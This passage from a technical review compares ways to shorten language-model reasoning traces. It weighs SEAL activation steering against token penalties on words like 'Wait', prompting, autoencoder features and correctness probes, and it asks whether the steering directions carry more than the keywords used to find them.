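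The last column shows the tokens saved by the penalty as a percentage of the tokens saved by SEAL. In the first row, the penalty saves 4,526 − 3,340 = 1,186 tokens and SEAL saves 4,526 − 3,154 = 1,372, so the share is 86%.

In five of the six rows, the penalty achieves more than three quarters of SEAL's saving. The exception is QwQ-32B-Preview, where it achieves only 37% and also lowers accuracy. The sampled test used QwQ-32B, a later model, so the difference between 37% and 102% may be due to the model as much as the decoding.

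SEAL is more accurate than the penalty in every row, but with sampling its lead averages only 0.9 percentage points, or between four and five problems out of 500. Because the lead is consistent, it may well be real, but it is small compared with the number of tokens both methods save.

SEAL's lead is larger on the programming tasks of LiveCodeBench, here with sampling:

| Model | Baseline | Penalty | SEAL | Penalty's share of SEAL's saving |
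|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 29.6%, 7,639 | 28.2%, 6,755 | 32.2%, 6,468 | 75% |
| 7B | 49.7%, 6,609 | 53.8%, 5,895 | 56.3%, 5,871 | 97% |
| QwQ-32B | 76.2%, 5,610 | 81.5%, 5,169 | 82.8%, 4,959 | 68% |

SEAL's accuracy is on average 2.6 points higher than the penalty's, and for the smallest model SEAL raises accuracy while the penalty lowers it. SEAL's vector came from mathematics traces, so its success on code is the best evidence in these tables that steering does something a penalty on "wait" doesn't.

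However, the two methods started from different words, since SEAL's labels also used 15 phrases, such as "let me check" and "another approach". When the vector was built from "Wait" and "Alternatively" alone, the 1.5B model with greedy decoding solved 25.3% of the programming tasks. With the penalty, it solved 25.8% in about as many tokens. So SEAL's lead on code disappears for this model once the words nearly match.

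On MATH-500, the same reduced vector was still 1.4 points more accurate than the penalty and used 225 fewer tokens. These are single runs of one small model, but they suggest that the longer word list accounts for at least part of SEAL's lead on code.

### Do models reword their checks?

Chen and colleagues instead argue that SEAL does better because a penalty works on individual words, and a model can express a recheck in many other ways. When they penalized the usual words, the model produced more reworded checks and changes of approach, while steering with SEAL led to fewer.

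When Vitenko banned the English words that open doubt paragraphs, Qwen3-1.7B in one example carried on checking its work in Chinese. Any method that relies on a list of English words can fail this way, as can any count of rechecks that uses the same list.

In most of the mathematics tests, the penalty still saved over three quarters as much as SEAL, so the rewording can't have cancelled most of the savings. Some of the remaining checks may also be useful. In a NoWait example from AMC 2023, Qwen3-32B originally derived essentially the same algebra five times. Under the ban, it dropped the repeated derivations but still discarded a false root and quickly tested its solution in both equations.

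A text-only method can also block whole expressions. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a program that checks at each step whether one more token would complete a banned expression, and blocks that token if so. After "let me double-", for example, it could block "check". By then the model has written most of the phrase and has to finish the sentence another way, which might disrupt the reasoning. Chen and colleagues' penalty covered only single words, so their test doesn't show how well a penalty on SEAL's full list would work.

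### Later side-by-side tests

In November 2026, Vitenko tested SEAL and two versions of a NoWait-style ban on the same 400 problems from the MATH test set, using Qwen3-1.7B and four sampled responses per problem. One version of the ban applied everywhere, and the other only at the paragraph breaks where his own steering method, VERS, acts. VERS adds a direction that he built by editing written descriptions of activations.

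| Method | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL, tuned | 18.6% | −1.75 points |
| Ban at paragraph breaks | 24.8% | −2.62 points |
| Ban everywhere | 30.5% | −5.06 points |
| VERS, half strength | 29.8% | −1.62 points |

SEAL lost less accuracy than banning words like "But" only at paragraph breaks, but it also saved fewer tokens, so neither is clearly better. Both hurt accuracy far less than banning those words everywhere, which suggests that the words are necessary in the middle of a paragraph. Where a text-only method acts can matter as much as which words it targets.

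Half-strength VERS saved more tokens than the ban at paragraph breaks, and its accuracy was 1.00 point higher, with a 95% interval from −0.38 to +2.38. An activation-based method can therefore save more than a word ban without a clear loss of accuracy. The ban acted at the same places as VERS, so the schedule doesn't explain VERS's advantage. The schedule doesn't explain SEAL's smaller saving either, because SEAL's vector saved only 19.5% when Vitenko added it on VERS's schedule and at the same strength.

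On 128 harder competition problems, the ban at paragraph breaks cut the 1.7B model's token use by 12.6% and its accuracy by 6.5 points, while SEAL with its default settings cut them by 3.7% and 4.3 points. With Qwen3-8B, the ban cut token use by 13.1% and accuracy by 2.6 points, while SEAL cut them by 6.3% and 2.1 points. SEAL's accuracy loss on Qwen3-8B could be due to chance. Even so, SEAL does not clearly protect accuracy on hard problems, where a useful check is most likely to matter.

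Better timing can also make a text-only method gentler. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CALM*, again found their words by counting. They took the eight commonest openings of reasoning steps from three models on five tests, then kept only "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". After each step, CALM asks the model for a trial answer in a separate branch. Once several trial answers in a row agree, it suppresses the three words and lets the model continue. In its softer version, the penalty depends on c, the number of times the model has used one of the words since then:

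penalty = 10 × (1 − ρ^c)

Here ρ is a setting between 0 and 1. The penalty starts at zero and approaches 10, so it doesn't affect the first recheck but makes repeated ones very unlikely.

With the soft version of CALM, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote 21.0% fewer tokens on average across five tests, and its accuracy rose from 64.59% to 66.47%. With a strict ban after agreement, it wrote 25.0% fewer and scored 65.73%. On MATH-500, the strict ban saved 26.1% of tokens with almost no change in accuracy (92.27% compared with 92.33%). SEAL saved 19% on the same model and test in Chen and colleagues' sampled runs, though with different settings. CALM uses the words of the trace and the model's own trial answers, so it is a text-only method, and on this evidence it can save about as much as SEAL.

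Nguyen and colleagues, in their October 2026 study of pruned models, compared SEAL with No-Repeat, a text-only method that blocks sequences of words the model has already written. They report results for three models, each at two levels of pruning. SEAL raised average accuracy across three tests in four of the six cases, once by only 0.1 points, and lowered it in the other two. With SEAL, more responses finished within the 16,384-token limit in nearly every test, so some of the responses it helped to finish must have been wrong.

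SEAL's average was higher than No-Repeat's in all six cases, but the difference came mostly from programming. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with half its weights removed, accuracy on code fell from 62.4% to 46.6% with No-Repeat and to 61.3% with SEAL. Code legitimately repeats itself, so a ban on repeated text suits it badly. On the hard MATH-500 problems, No-Repeat scored higher than SEAL in four of the six cases. Nguyen and colleagues did not test a penalty on "Wait", a closer match to SEAL.

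### Asking for less reflection

A prompt is the cheapest text-only method. Zhuang and colleagues added a request to "use less reflection" to the prompt for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with greedy decoding and a limit of 4,096 tokens:

| Method | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Average words | Reflection keywords per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60.8% | 1,547 | 39.1 |
| Prompt | 67.2% | 1,116 | 24.3 |
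| SEAL | 73.4% | 1,103 | 10.3 |

The prompt shortened responses almost as much as SEAL did, by 431 words compared with 444, but raised accuracy only half as much. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that reflection is hard to control by prompting. Their figures only partly support this, because the prompt removed more than a third of the reflection keywords. They also tried only a few wordings.

With sampled decoding, the gap in accuracy between prompting and steering nearly disappears. On MATH-500, Vitenko's instruction "Solve concisely. Avoid repeating calculations or explanations." reduced Qwen3-1.7B's token use by 23.9% and lowered accuracy by 1.75 points. Steering with the difference-in-means direction that he built from "Wait" paragraphs reduced token use by 20.1% and lowered accuracy by 1.45 points. VERS at full strength reduced token use by 31.3% but lowered accuracy by 3.05 points.

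On the full GSM8K test, the prompt saved 34.9% with almost no change in accuracy, while VERS saved 45.8% but lowered accuracy by 0.82 points. On a set of 322 questions that included every question the model had sometimes failed, the prompt raised accuracy by 2.64 points. Vitenko concludes that VERS gains little over a prompt on easy questions.

Prompts may fall short on harder problems. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) compares a prompt with an internal method in three mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. The internal method suppresses selected sub-networks, rather than adding a direction to the model's activations, to change its reasoning. On MATH-500, the prompt saved between 17% and 29% of tokens, and the internal method saved between 23% and 62%. On AIME problems, the prompt made Gemma-4's responses 0.6% longer and lowered accuracy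 by 7.3 points, while the internal method made them 24.9% shorter and raised accuracy by 2.2 points. For the two Qwen models, the prompt saved 5.7% and 12.0% of tokens on AIME, and the internal method saved 22.0% and 18.6%.

### What a fair comparison needs

Short limits on response length exaggerate gains in accuracy. A response usually counts as wrong if the limit cuts it off before the final answer. If the limit cut off the trace about twelve pens during its rechecks, the model would get no credit for finding £8 in the first thought. Any method that makes more responses fit within the limit can therefore raise the score without improving the reasoning. Zhuang and colleagues' version of SEAL gained 24.4 points over the unsteered model with a limit of 1,024 tokens, but only 12.6 points with a limit of 4,096.

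Greedy decoding exaggerates them too, probably because it leaves small models stuck in loops that almost any change to the probabilities can break. Chen and colleagues' results with a penalty on reflection words alone fit this explanation. With greedy decoding, the penalty raised the 1.5B model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 8.0 points while saving only 2% of its tokens. With sampling, the penalty saved 15% and lowered accuracy by 1.1 points.

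These effects help penalties as well as steering, so they inflate each method's gain over the baseline more than the difference between them. For the 1.5B model, sampling removed most of SEAL's gain on MATH-500, but SEAL's lead over the penalty only fell from 1.4 points to 1.3. Another team's sampled runs also suggest that SEAL's accuracy gain is unreliable. In their tests of CREST, Zhang and colleagues found that SEAL cut the 7B model's average response on MATH-500 by 17%, but accuracy fell by 0.4 points.

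A fair test should therefore use sampled decoding, several runs of each problem and a length limit that few responses reach. It should count every token, including trial answers such as CALM's, as Vitenko did for the early-stopping method DEER. The penalty should cover every phrase used to assign the steering labels, such as "let me check".

Existing tests haven't tuned the two methods equally. Chen and colleagues tried four penalty strengths, but they chose both a strength and a layer for SEAL. Vitenko tuned SEAL but compared it with bans, which have no adjustable strength. Chen and colleagues generally got their best results with a penalty of 3 rather than 20, so a penalty milder than a ban might have reduced the accuracy of Vitenko's model less.

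Finally, the two methods should be compared at equal token savings. Otherwise, one may look more accurate only because it intervenes less. *Steering Large Reasoning Models Towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* partly addresses this by plotting accuracy against token count, since some of the methods it tests save more tokens but lose a lot of accuracy. A stricter test would adjust each method until the savings match and then compare accuracy. None of these studies did this for SEAL and a token penalty.

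Vitenko's figures allow a rough estimate of how such a test might turn out. Suppose that weakening the ban at paragraph breaks into a penalty reduced its token savings and its accuracy loss in proportion. On the 400 MATH problems, a penalty that saved 18.6% of tokens, as SEAL did, would then lower accuracy by 1.97 points. SEAL lowered it by 1.75, a difference of less than one problem. On the competition problems with Qwen3-8B, a penalty that matched SEAL's saving of 6.3% would lower accuracy by about 1.3 points, compared with 2.1 for SEAL. This estimate may even understate how well a penalty would do, because when Vitenko halved the strength of VERS, it kept more than 90% of its savings on the MATH problems and lost only about half as much accuracy.

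## Does the direction carry more than the words used to find it?

A penalty on "Wait" saved most of the tokens that SEAL saved, perhaps because the two methods do the same thing. An activation from just before "Wait" may encode little more than a preference for that word. If so, steering away from that activation would mainly make the model less likely to write "Wait", as the penalty does.

All steering changes the probabilities of words, because a model outputs only words. The deflationary reading is the narrower claim that the direction raises or lowers the probabilities of the same few words by about the same amount wherever researchers apply it. Chen and colleagues observed that SEAL also reduced reworded checks, which is some evidence against this claim.

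*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which the deflationary reading is exactly right. In that model, the activation feeds straight into the output probabilities, with no further layers. Steering with strength α multiplies the probability of each token z by

e^(αM(z))

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. M(z) measures how much more one group of examples favours the token than the other group does. If αM(z) is −3 for "Wait" and zero for every other token, steering is identical to a token penalty of 3. Real models have more layers above the point where researchers add the vector, so the question is how much those layers change its effect.

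### Reading a direction as words

A model's last step multiplies the newest token's activation by a matrix that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The results are the logits. Researchers can multiply a steering direction v by the same matrix, W:

scores = Wv

Each score estimates how much adding v just before the last step would raise or lower that token's logit. This method is called *vocabulary projection*, and its best-known form is the *logit lens*.

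In the earlier example with two-number activations, the direction away from rechecks was (2, −3). Suppose the rows are (0, 1) for "Wait", (1, 0) for "So" and (3, 2) for "triangle". The scores are then −3 for "Wait", 2 for "So" and 0 for "triangle". Adding this direction at the end of the network would penalize "Wait" by 3 and boost "So" by 2.

The direction (2, 0) scores zero for "Wait". Adding it at the end of the network wouldn't change that word's logit, but adding it ten layers earlier might, because the layers in between compute new values from it. A low score therefore rules out only a direct effect on the word. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues describe this as the main limitation of the technique, which assumes that activations partway through the network use the same coordinates as the output vocabulary.

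### A direction from before the backtracking

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, applied the test to directions for backtracking. They compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, with Llama-3.1-8B, the *base model* it was trained from.

The reasoning model answered 300 prompts from ten categories, and GPT-4o marked the sentences in which the model backtracked. Ward and colleagues then recorded activations 8 to 13 tokens before each of those sentences, usually near the start of the previous sentence. In the trace about twelve pens, the recording would cover roughly "so the total is 4", before "Wait". They averaged these activations and subtracted the average over all the traces to get a direction. At layer 10 of 32, where steering worked best, directions computed from these earlier activations caused more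 backtracking than directions computed from activations at the backtracking itself.

They also had the base model read the same traces and computed a direction from its activations. The two directions were largely parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either one to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, and the base model's direction worked about as well as the reasoning model's own. Neither direction had this effect on the base model.

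For the projection test, Ward and colleagues averaged the scores of all tokens containing "wait" or "but". At layer 10, the direction from the base model gave these tokens no significant boost. Directions from later layers did boost them, but were less effective for steering. Ward and colleagues conclude that the layer-10 direction captures a more abstract concept that helps cause backtracking. They don't know what the concept is. In their summary of the work, they say they looked into whether it might be something like uncertainty but got no clear result.

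The difference between the two models is further evidence against the direction acting directly on the word "Wait". If the direction simply raised the word's logit, the base model should also have written it more often, unless the word's starting probability in that model was too low for the boost to show. More plausibly, the reasoning model's later layers learned during training to respond to this direction by backtracking.

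Ward and colleagues also compared the backtracking direction with five other additions to the activations: the average activation, random noise, a scaled copy of the current activation, a direction for deduction and a direction for restating the problem. All five produced far fewer "Wait"s than the backtracking direction, so its effect isn't just the result of disturbing the activations.

### How strong is this evidence?

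Ward and colleagues measured success by the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". A direction that only made the model write "Wait" would score as well on this measure as one that made it reconsider its work. To see how much this mattered, they compared the keyword "wait" with GPT-4o's labels. Without steering, GPT-4o labelled 63% of the sentences containing the keyword as backtracking. At the strongest setting they tested, it labelled only 48% of them as backtracking.

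That fall is evidence against the abstract interpretation. If steering had made real backtracking more common, a larger share of the flagged sentences should have been genuine. Strong steering probably added some "Wait"s that didn't begin any backtracking. Ward and colleagues' own reading of the keyword sentences is more favourable. They judged about 83% to be real backtracking, and found that GPT-4o had given some of these other labels, such as uncertainty.

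Random noise also raised the frequency of "Wait", though much less than the direction did. The text stayed coherent, and the model seemed to backtrack more. A model may therefore write "Wait" partly because something has disturbed its state, which could account for a small part of any steering effect in this direction.

The direction was also a poor probe for backtracking. It was present throughout the traces, and the model sometimes backtracked without it or carried on normally with it. Ward and colleagues suggest that it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. An engineer trying to shorten traces therefore can't use the direction to predict when a recheck is coming, let alone whether it will be useful. Ward and colleagues studied one reasoning model and didn't measure token savings or accuracy.

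The projection result is weaker evidence than it looks, because later layers can turn a direction with no readable words into a specific word. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) built difference-in-means directions for 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb in the past tense. Each direction was the average activation for prompts with worked examples minus the average for prompts without them. On some tasks, adding the direction gave over 90% accuracy, yet projecting it onto the vocabulary mostly gave fragments such as "deo" and "oman". Across six models, on average at most 3.5% of the 50 highest-scoring tokens were correct answers to any question in the task.

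Nadaf's tasks have a different answer for each question, so a direction for "past tense" has no single word to match. A direction that only promoted "Wait" would match one word, so a projection should find it more easily. But Nadaf's best results came from adding directions in early layers, much as Ward and colleagues did. Ward and colleagues' direction could therefore still boost "Wait" indirectly, even though its projection at layer 10 doesn't show the word. The direction's failure to affect the base model is better evidence that it does something else.

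### Features that respond to words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, reach a much more sceptical conclusion about a related technique. They studied 22 combinations of model, layer and set of reasoning text, using sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on six models. For each combination, they picked the 100 autoencoder features whose activity differed most between reasoning traces and ordinary web text, since earlier studies had called such features "reasoning features".

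They then found the words that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few into the web text. Some versions added three separate words, and others added short phrases or words with their usual context. If a feature represented reasoning, a few stray words shouldn't have activated it. Depending on the configuration, between 45% and 90% of the features became measurably more active.

These percentages include weak effects. Ma and colleagues also tried several ways of inserting the words and counted the strongest result, which makes a positive result more likely. In the 14 configurations they report in most detail, the share of features with a large effect ranged from 23% to 66%. At layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model Ward and colleagues also used, 77% of the features responded to inserted words with one set of reasoning traces and 59% with another.

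Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the features that had passed this test. They used Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, to generate a hypothesis about what each feature detected. Over up to ten rounds, the model then tried to write text that fitted the hypothesis and activated the feature but contained no reasoning. It also tried to paraphrase reasoning passages so that they kept their meaning but no longer activated the feature. None of the 248 features met the criteria for representing reasoning. Many responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

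This standard is demanding, because a feature that responded correctly to most text could still fail if a capable model searched for exceptions. But the paraphrases do identify a serious problem. If a feature stops responding when a passage is reworded without changing its reasoning, the feature depends at least partly on the wording.

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found both kinds of feature in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They trained a network similar to a sparse autoencoder on activations from layer 15 of both the reasoning model and its base model. They estimated how much each of the network's 32,768 features affected the probability of "wait" just before the model wrote the word, and examined the 50 features that raised that probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

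When Troitskii and colleagues amplified the features that made "Wait" more likely, many quickly made the model write "WaitWait" over and over. Their best guess is that these features contribute to the word itself, and it is unclear whether they trigger any reasoning. Some of the features that made "Wait" less likely led the model to return to an earlier step, express uncertainty or wrap up. These observations come from steering a single example, but they suggest that an average of activations taken just before "Wait" may mix a preference for the word with signals about what to do next. Recording activations 8 to 13 tokens earlier, as Ward and colleagues did, should reduce the part of the average that reflects only the preference for the word.

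### Why sparsity favours words

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why sparse autoencoders might pick up cues such as "wait" more readily than reasoning. In their simplified model, the activation for a piece of reasoning is

h = av₁ + bg

where v₁ is the direction of a cue that appears in most traces. The vector g covers everything that varies from one trace to another, such as phrasing and the way the model divides up the problem, and it is spread over many other directions. The numbers a and b set the sizes of the two parts.

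A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct h, with a penalty, weighted by λ, for using its features. In this model, the solution with the lowest loss shrinks every component by λ/2 and sets any component smaller than that to zero. Suppose that a and b are both 1, λ is 0.4 and g is spread over 100 directions. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8, which leaves 64% of its squared length. The varied part starts out about as long as the cue, but each of its 100 components is typically only about 0.1, so nearly all of them fall below 0.2 and are set to zero, leaving about 1% of its squared length. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected squared length left in the varied part has an upper bound that shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows.

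SEAL's vector is a difference in means, which has no such penalty, so this argument doesn't apply to it. But averaging can have a similar effect for a different reason. In Ma and colleagues' model, g is random with an average of zero, so it cancels out over many examples. The difference in means would then be av₁, the cue alone. A direction can carry more than the cue only if rechecks have something else in common on average, such as a state of doubt, and the mathematics doesn't establish whether they do.

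The experiments also leave open whether a difference-in-means direction carries more than the words used to find it. Ma and colleagues tested features one at a time, and they say that information about reasoning may be spread over many features. A difference in means could combine many such weak features into one direction. Their candidate features also separate reasoning from web text, whereas SEAL separates rechecks from other reasoning. Finally, they studied when a feature is active, but a steering direction only has to change what the model does. Ward and colleagues' direction, for example, was a poor probe but still had a strong effect when they added it to the model's activations.

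However, if steering along a direction changes behaviour, that is only weak evidence that the direction represents reflection. Ma and colleagues point out that steering with a feature that detects only "wait" could make the model write the word more often and change the text that follows. A preference for the word could also explain two results that might seem to show that a direction carries more. SEAL's vector transferred from mathematics to code, but models write "Wait" in both. Reflection Steering removes the signal its direction shares with reasoning in general, but this would leave a preference for "Wait" that is specific to rechecks.

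### Does the answer depend on the layer?

Vectors trained by reinforcement learning help answer this question because their training uses no labels from the reasoning text. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) left the model's weights unchanged and trained only one vector per layer, with correct answers as the reward. This raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on grade-school problems from 66.0% to 87.2%, exactly the same as training the whole model.

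When projected onto the vocabulary, these vectors matched programming terms and people's names at layer 2, words such as "correctness" and "precision" at layer 17, and connectives such as "because" and "however" at layer 30. A language model grouped the words into topics, and it would probably have found a topic in any list, so the programming terms and names may mean little. Sinii and colleagues caution that the projection leaves out whatever the later layers do with the vector.

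A follow-up study tested each layer separately. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained a single vector at one layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, then repeated the process for every other layer. They measured average accuracy on six mathematics tests:

| What they trained | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3% |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4% |
| Vector at the second-to-last layer | 36.9% |
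| Vector at the best middle layers | about 40% |
| Whole model | 43.8% |

The deflationary reading is essentially correct for a vector added at the last layer. No later layer processes the vector, so it can only shift the logits by about the same amounts at every step. In the projection, its best match was "To", and it raised that word's probability mostly at the first token of the response, where "To" was already a plausible opening. When Sinii and colleagues instead put "To" at the start of each response from the untrained model, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

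The vector from one layer earlier also promoted "To", but it favoured words about the working too, such as "calculations" in place of "solution". When Sinii and colleagues added this vector after the last layer instead of before it, its benefit fell to about that of the last-layer vector. The rest of its gain therefore depended on how the last layer transformed it, mainly in the part that processes each token separately.

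The best middle-layer vectors gained about 26 points, compared with 15 for the last layer. Training should have brought the last-layer vector close to the best result possible from adding a fixed bonus or penalty to each word's logit. If it did, around two fifths of the middle-layer gain came from something that no such adjustment could provide. The source of that part is unclear because Sinii and colleagues could not trace the middle-layer effects to particular parts of the model. As the effects of these vectors passed through the network, they became nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained at later layers, so a middle-layer vector doesn't work by recreating a later one.

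The pattern was similar but weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the last-layer vector promoted "Step" and accounted for less of the gain from training the whole model. These vectors raise accuracy in models that don't yet reason at length, so the proportions may not hold for vectors that discourage rechecks.

A match with "Wait" in a late layer doesn't prove that a direction came from the word, either. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into reasoning traces. Models often carried the error through to the end of the trace but then gave the correct final answer. To build a direction without keywords, Phan and colleagues averaged the activations over those answers and subtracted the average for answers that followed correct reasoning. Yet in a late layer of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek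 model, the direction's top match was "Wait", followed by words for "but" and "however" in Chinese and English.

Phan and colleagues appended "Wait" whenever the models were about to stop, which helped them recover from the inserted errors. Adding this direction as well raised accuracy further, however many times "Wait" was appended. The steered models may also have written more "Wait"s of their own, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the direction from the word. Still, a direction can promote "Wait" because it represents a conflict the model has detected, in which case the word is a result of that detection.

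Conversely, a direction built without any words from the trace can act largely through one token. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded activations before the reasoning began and subtracted the average for easy questions from the average for hard ones. Steering against this direction shortened the traces and raised the logit of the token that ends the reasoning far more than it changed the logits of random tokens. The source of the labels therefore doesn't determine how a direction takes effect.

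So the layer matters, which limits how far Ward and colleagues' result applies to methods that shorten traces. They recorded activations well before the backtracking and steered about a third of the way up the network. SEAL records them at the blank line next to each thought and steers much nearer the output. Both choices bring SEAL closer to the word "Wait", so its direction is more likely than Ward and colleagues' to carry only the words used to find it.

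Projecting SEAL's vector onto the vocabulary would be a quick first check, but measuring the vector's effect in different contexts would be more informative. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes between uses of "wait" before and after a jump in the probability of the answer. Before the jump, the word tends to introduce a new line of thought, and afterwards it tends to introduce a check of what the model has already found. A uniform penalty on "wait" treats both uses alike. If SEAL's vector mainly suppressed the later uses, it would carry information that the word alone doesn't.

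A more decisive experiment would compare steered and unsteered runs, with all the keywords Chen and colleagues used to find SEAL's vector banned in both. If steering still reduces rechecks, as judged by a reader who doesn't know which traces were steered, the vector must do more than suppress those words.

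## Can activations reveal ways to shorten reasoning that nobody first read in the text?

Someone has to notice rechecking in the text before they can choose keywords for it, so a steering direction built from those keywords can't show whether activations alone would have revealed the behaviour. Testing this requires a method that doesn't start from a named behaviour. Some newer methods look for patterns in unlabelled activations, and others start from a score, such as the model's certainty or whether its answer so far is right. Even when one of these methods works, the same signal may have been available in the model's output.

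### An autoencoder trained without labels

RISE begins much as SEAL does. Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 500 MATH training problems, split the responses into steps, and recorded the activation at the delimiter that ends each step. SEAL labels the steps next, whereas RISE trains a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on the unlabelled activations. Each feature has a direction that the autoencoder adds to its reconstruction whenever the feature is active.

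The features have no names at this stage. To find the ones for reflection, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 label the steps and looked for the features that responded most strongly to steps labelled reflection. They dropped features that also responded strongly to other kinds of step and averaged the directions of the rest. This gives a vector w, and at the end of each step they change the activation to

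h′ = h − α(w · h)w

With α = 1, this removes the activation's entire component along w. On AIME 2025, the average number of reflection steps fell from 90.5 to 73.6 with α = 1 and to 58.6 with α = 1.5. Steering in the opposite direction at the same two strengths raised the average to 131.0 and 166.9. The vector came from mathematics, but it also reduced reflection on graduate-level science questions, from 53.2 steps to 45.4, and on logic puzzles, from 35.6 to 26.0.

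This procedure uses text when a program splits the response into steps, when GPT-5 names the features, and when someone counts reflections afterwards. The naming matters most because it determines which behaviour the method suppresses. The autoencoder produced 2,048 candidate features without help, but a reader then selected the ones for a behaviour people already knew about. The names may also overstate what the features represent, given Ma and colleagues' evidence that such features often follow lexical cues.

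### Searching for certainty

Zhang and colleagues also tried a way of choosing features that doesn't use GPT-5's labels. It relies on *entropy*, a measure of how undecided the model is about its next token:

entropy = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. If "Wait" and "So" each have a probability of 50%, the entropy is 0.69. If "So" has 95% and "Wait" has 5%, it is 0.20.

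They gave each feature an adjustable score, added all the feature directions to the activation in proportion to their scores, and used an optimizer to find the scores that minimized the average entropy. They built what they call a confidence vector from the highest-scoring features. The search does not refer to reflection or to any particular word.

Steering with this vector on AIME 2025 reduced reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and changes of approach from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one question out of 30. The vector chosen with GPT-5's labels removed 19% of reflection steps at α = 1, compared with 63% for this one, although the two vectors may not be equally strong in other respects.

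The search was given no information about rechecking, yet it ended up suppressing it. Before steering, the most frequent openings of steps included "Wait" and "Alternatively", and afterwards they were mostly numbers and other signs of calculation. This is good evidence that rechecking isn't just a category readers impose on the text, but it was already a known kind of waste. Zhang and colleagues describe confidence as a new behaviour that is hard to define by words, but they chose entropy as the target because earlier studies had connected it with reasoning.

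Entropy is also a property of the output probabilities, so the signal that guided the search was available without activations. The steering may also have been possible without them. Zhang and colleagues steered at the last layer, where the model converts an activation directly into word scores. Removing the part of h along w therefore raises or lowers the scores of a fixed set of words, by an amount that depends on the size of that part, though a final rescaling complicates this slightly. In effect, the confidence vector is a list of token penalties and bonuses whose strength varies with context. Someone could search for such a list directly by adjusting word scores until the entropy falls.

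An obvious comparison would be with lowering the sampling temperature, which also makes the model's choices more certain but doesn't favour particular words. If lowering the temperature reduced reflection just as much, the features would have contributed little.

Zhang and colleagues instead compared SEAL and the penalty on thought-switching words with a more elaborate version of RISE, which takes the top three confidence vectors and learns how much of each to use for each question. They report accuracy gains of up to 4.66 points and a 13.69% reduction in tokens on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but don't state in the text which baseline each figure refers to. SEAL and the penalty apply the same settings to every question, so the comparison favours RISE and can't show how much of the benefit comes from finding features without labels and how much from adjusting to each question.

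### Can a probe tell when the answer is already right?

In the trace about twelve pens, the most useful fact for an engineer would be that £8 is correct, because the model could then stop after the first thought. The words "so the total is 4 × £2 = £8" would look much the same if the calculation were wrong, so a keyword list can't show whether the answer is right.

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether activations can be used to predict if an intermediate answer is correct. (Anqi Zhang led this study, and Zhenyu Zhang led RISE.) They split reasoning traces into paragraphs at blank lines and started a new chunk at each paragraph that contained one of seven keywords, such as "wait" or "verify". Gemini 2.0 Flash then found the answer in each chunk and compared it with the correct one. They trained a small classifier to predict whether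 the chunk's answer was correct from the last-layer activation at the end of the chunk. A linear probe was often enough.

The text therefore determined where to look, but the label came from an answer key, so nobody had to judge whether a passage was reflective or redundant.

The probes were measured by *AUC*, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored above 0.7 on tests like the ones they were trained on, and the probe for a 32-billion-parameter model scored above 0.9 on AIME problems. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a probe trained on grade-school problems scored 0.80 on MATH, close to the 0.84 of a probe trained on MATH itself. The grade-school probe scored only 0.56 on logic puzzles. It seems to detect signs of correctness specific to mathematics more than general ones.

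To test whether this could save tokens, Zhang and colleagues cut finished traces from the same Llama model at the first answer that the probe scored above a threshold. A threshold of 0.85 removed about 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 removed 19% without changing accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at the same number of tokens.

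They also claim that the activations predict correctness before the model has written the answer. A tenth of the way through a chunk, the probe was right about 65% of the time, compared with 79% at its best. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. About 77% of this model's intermediate answers were correct, so always predicting "correct" would score about 77% if every chunk counted equally. (The training deliberately gave the rarer wrong answers extra weight, which tends to lower plain accuracy, so AUC is a fairer measure.)

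More importantly, the answer is often already in the text. The Llama model's test traces had almost seven chunks per problem, so most chunks came after an earlier answer. In the pens trace, a probe reading the start of "Wait, let me check that" would be predicting an answer, £8, that the model had already written one line earlier. The probe might also recognize easy questions, whose answers are usually right. A stricter test would use only the first chunk of each trace and compare the probe with a prediction made from the question alone.

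### Stopping from the output

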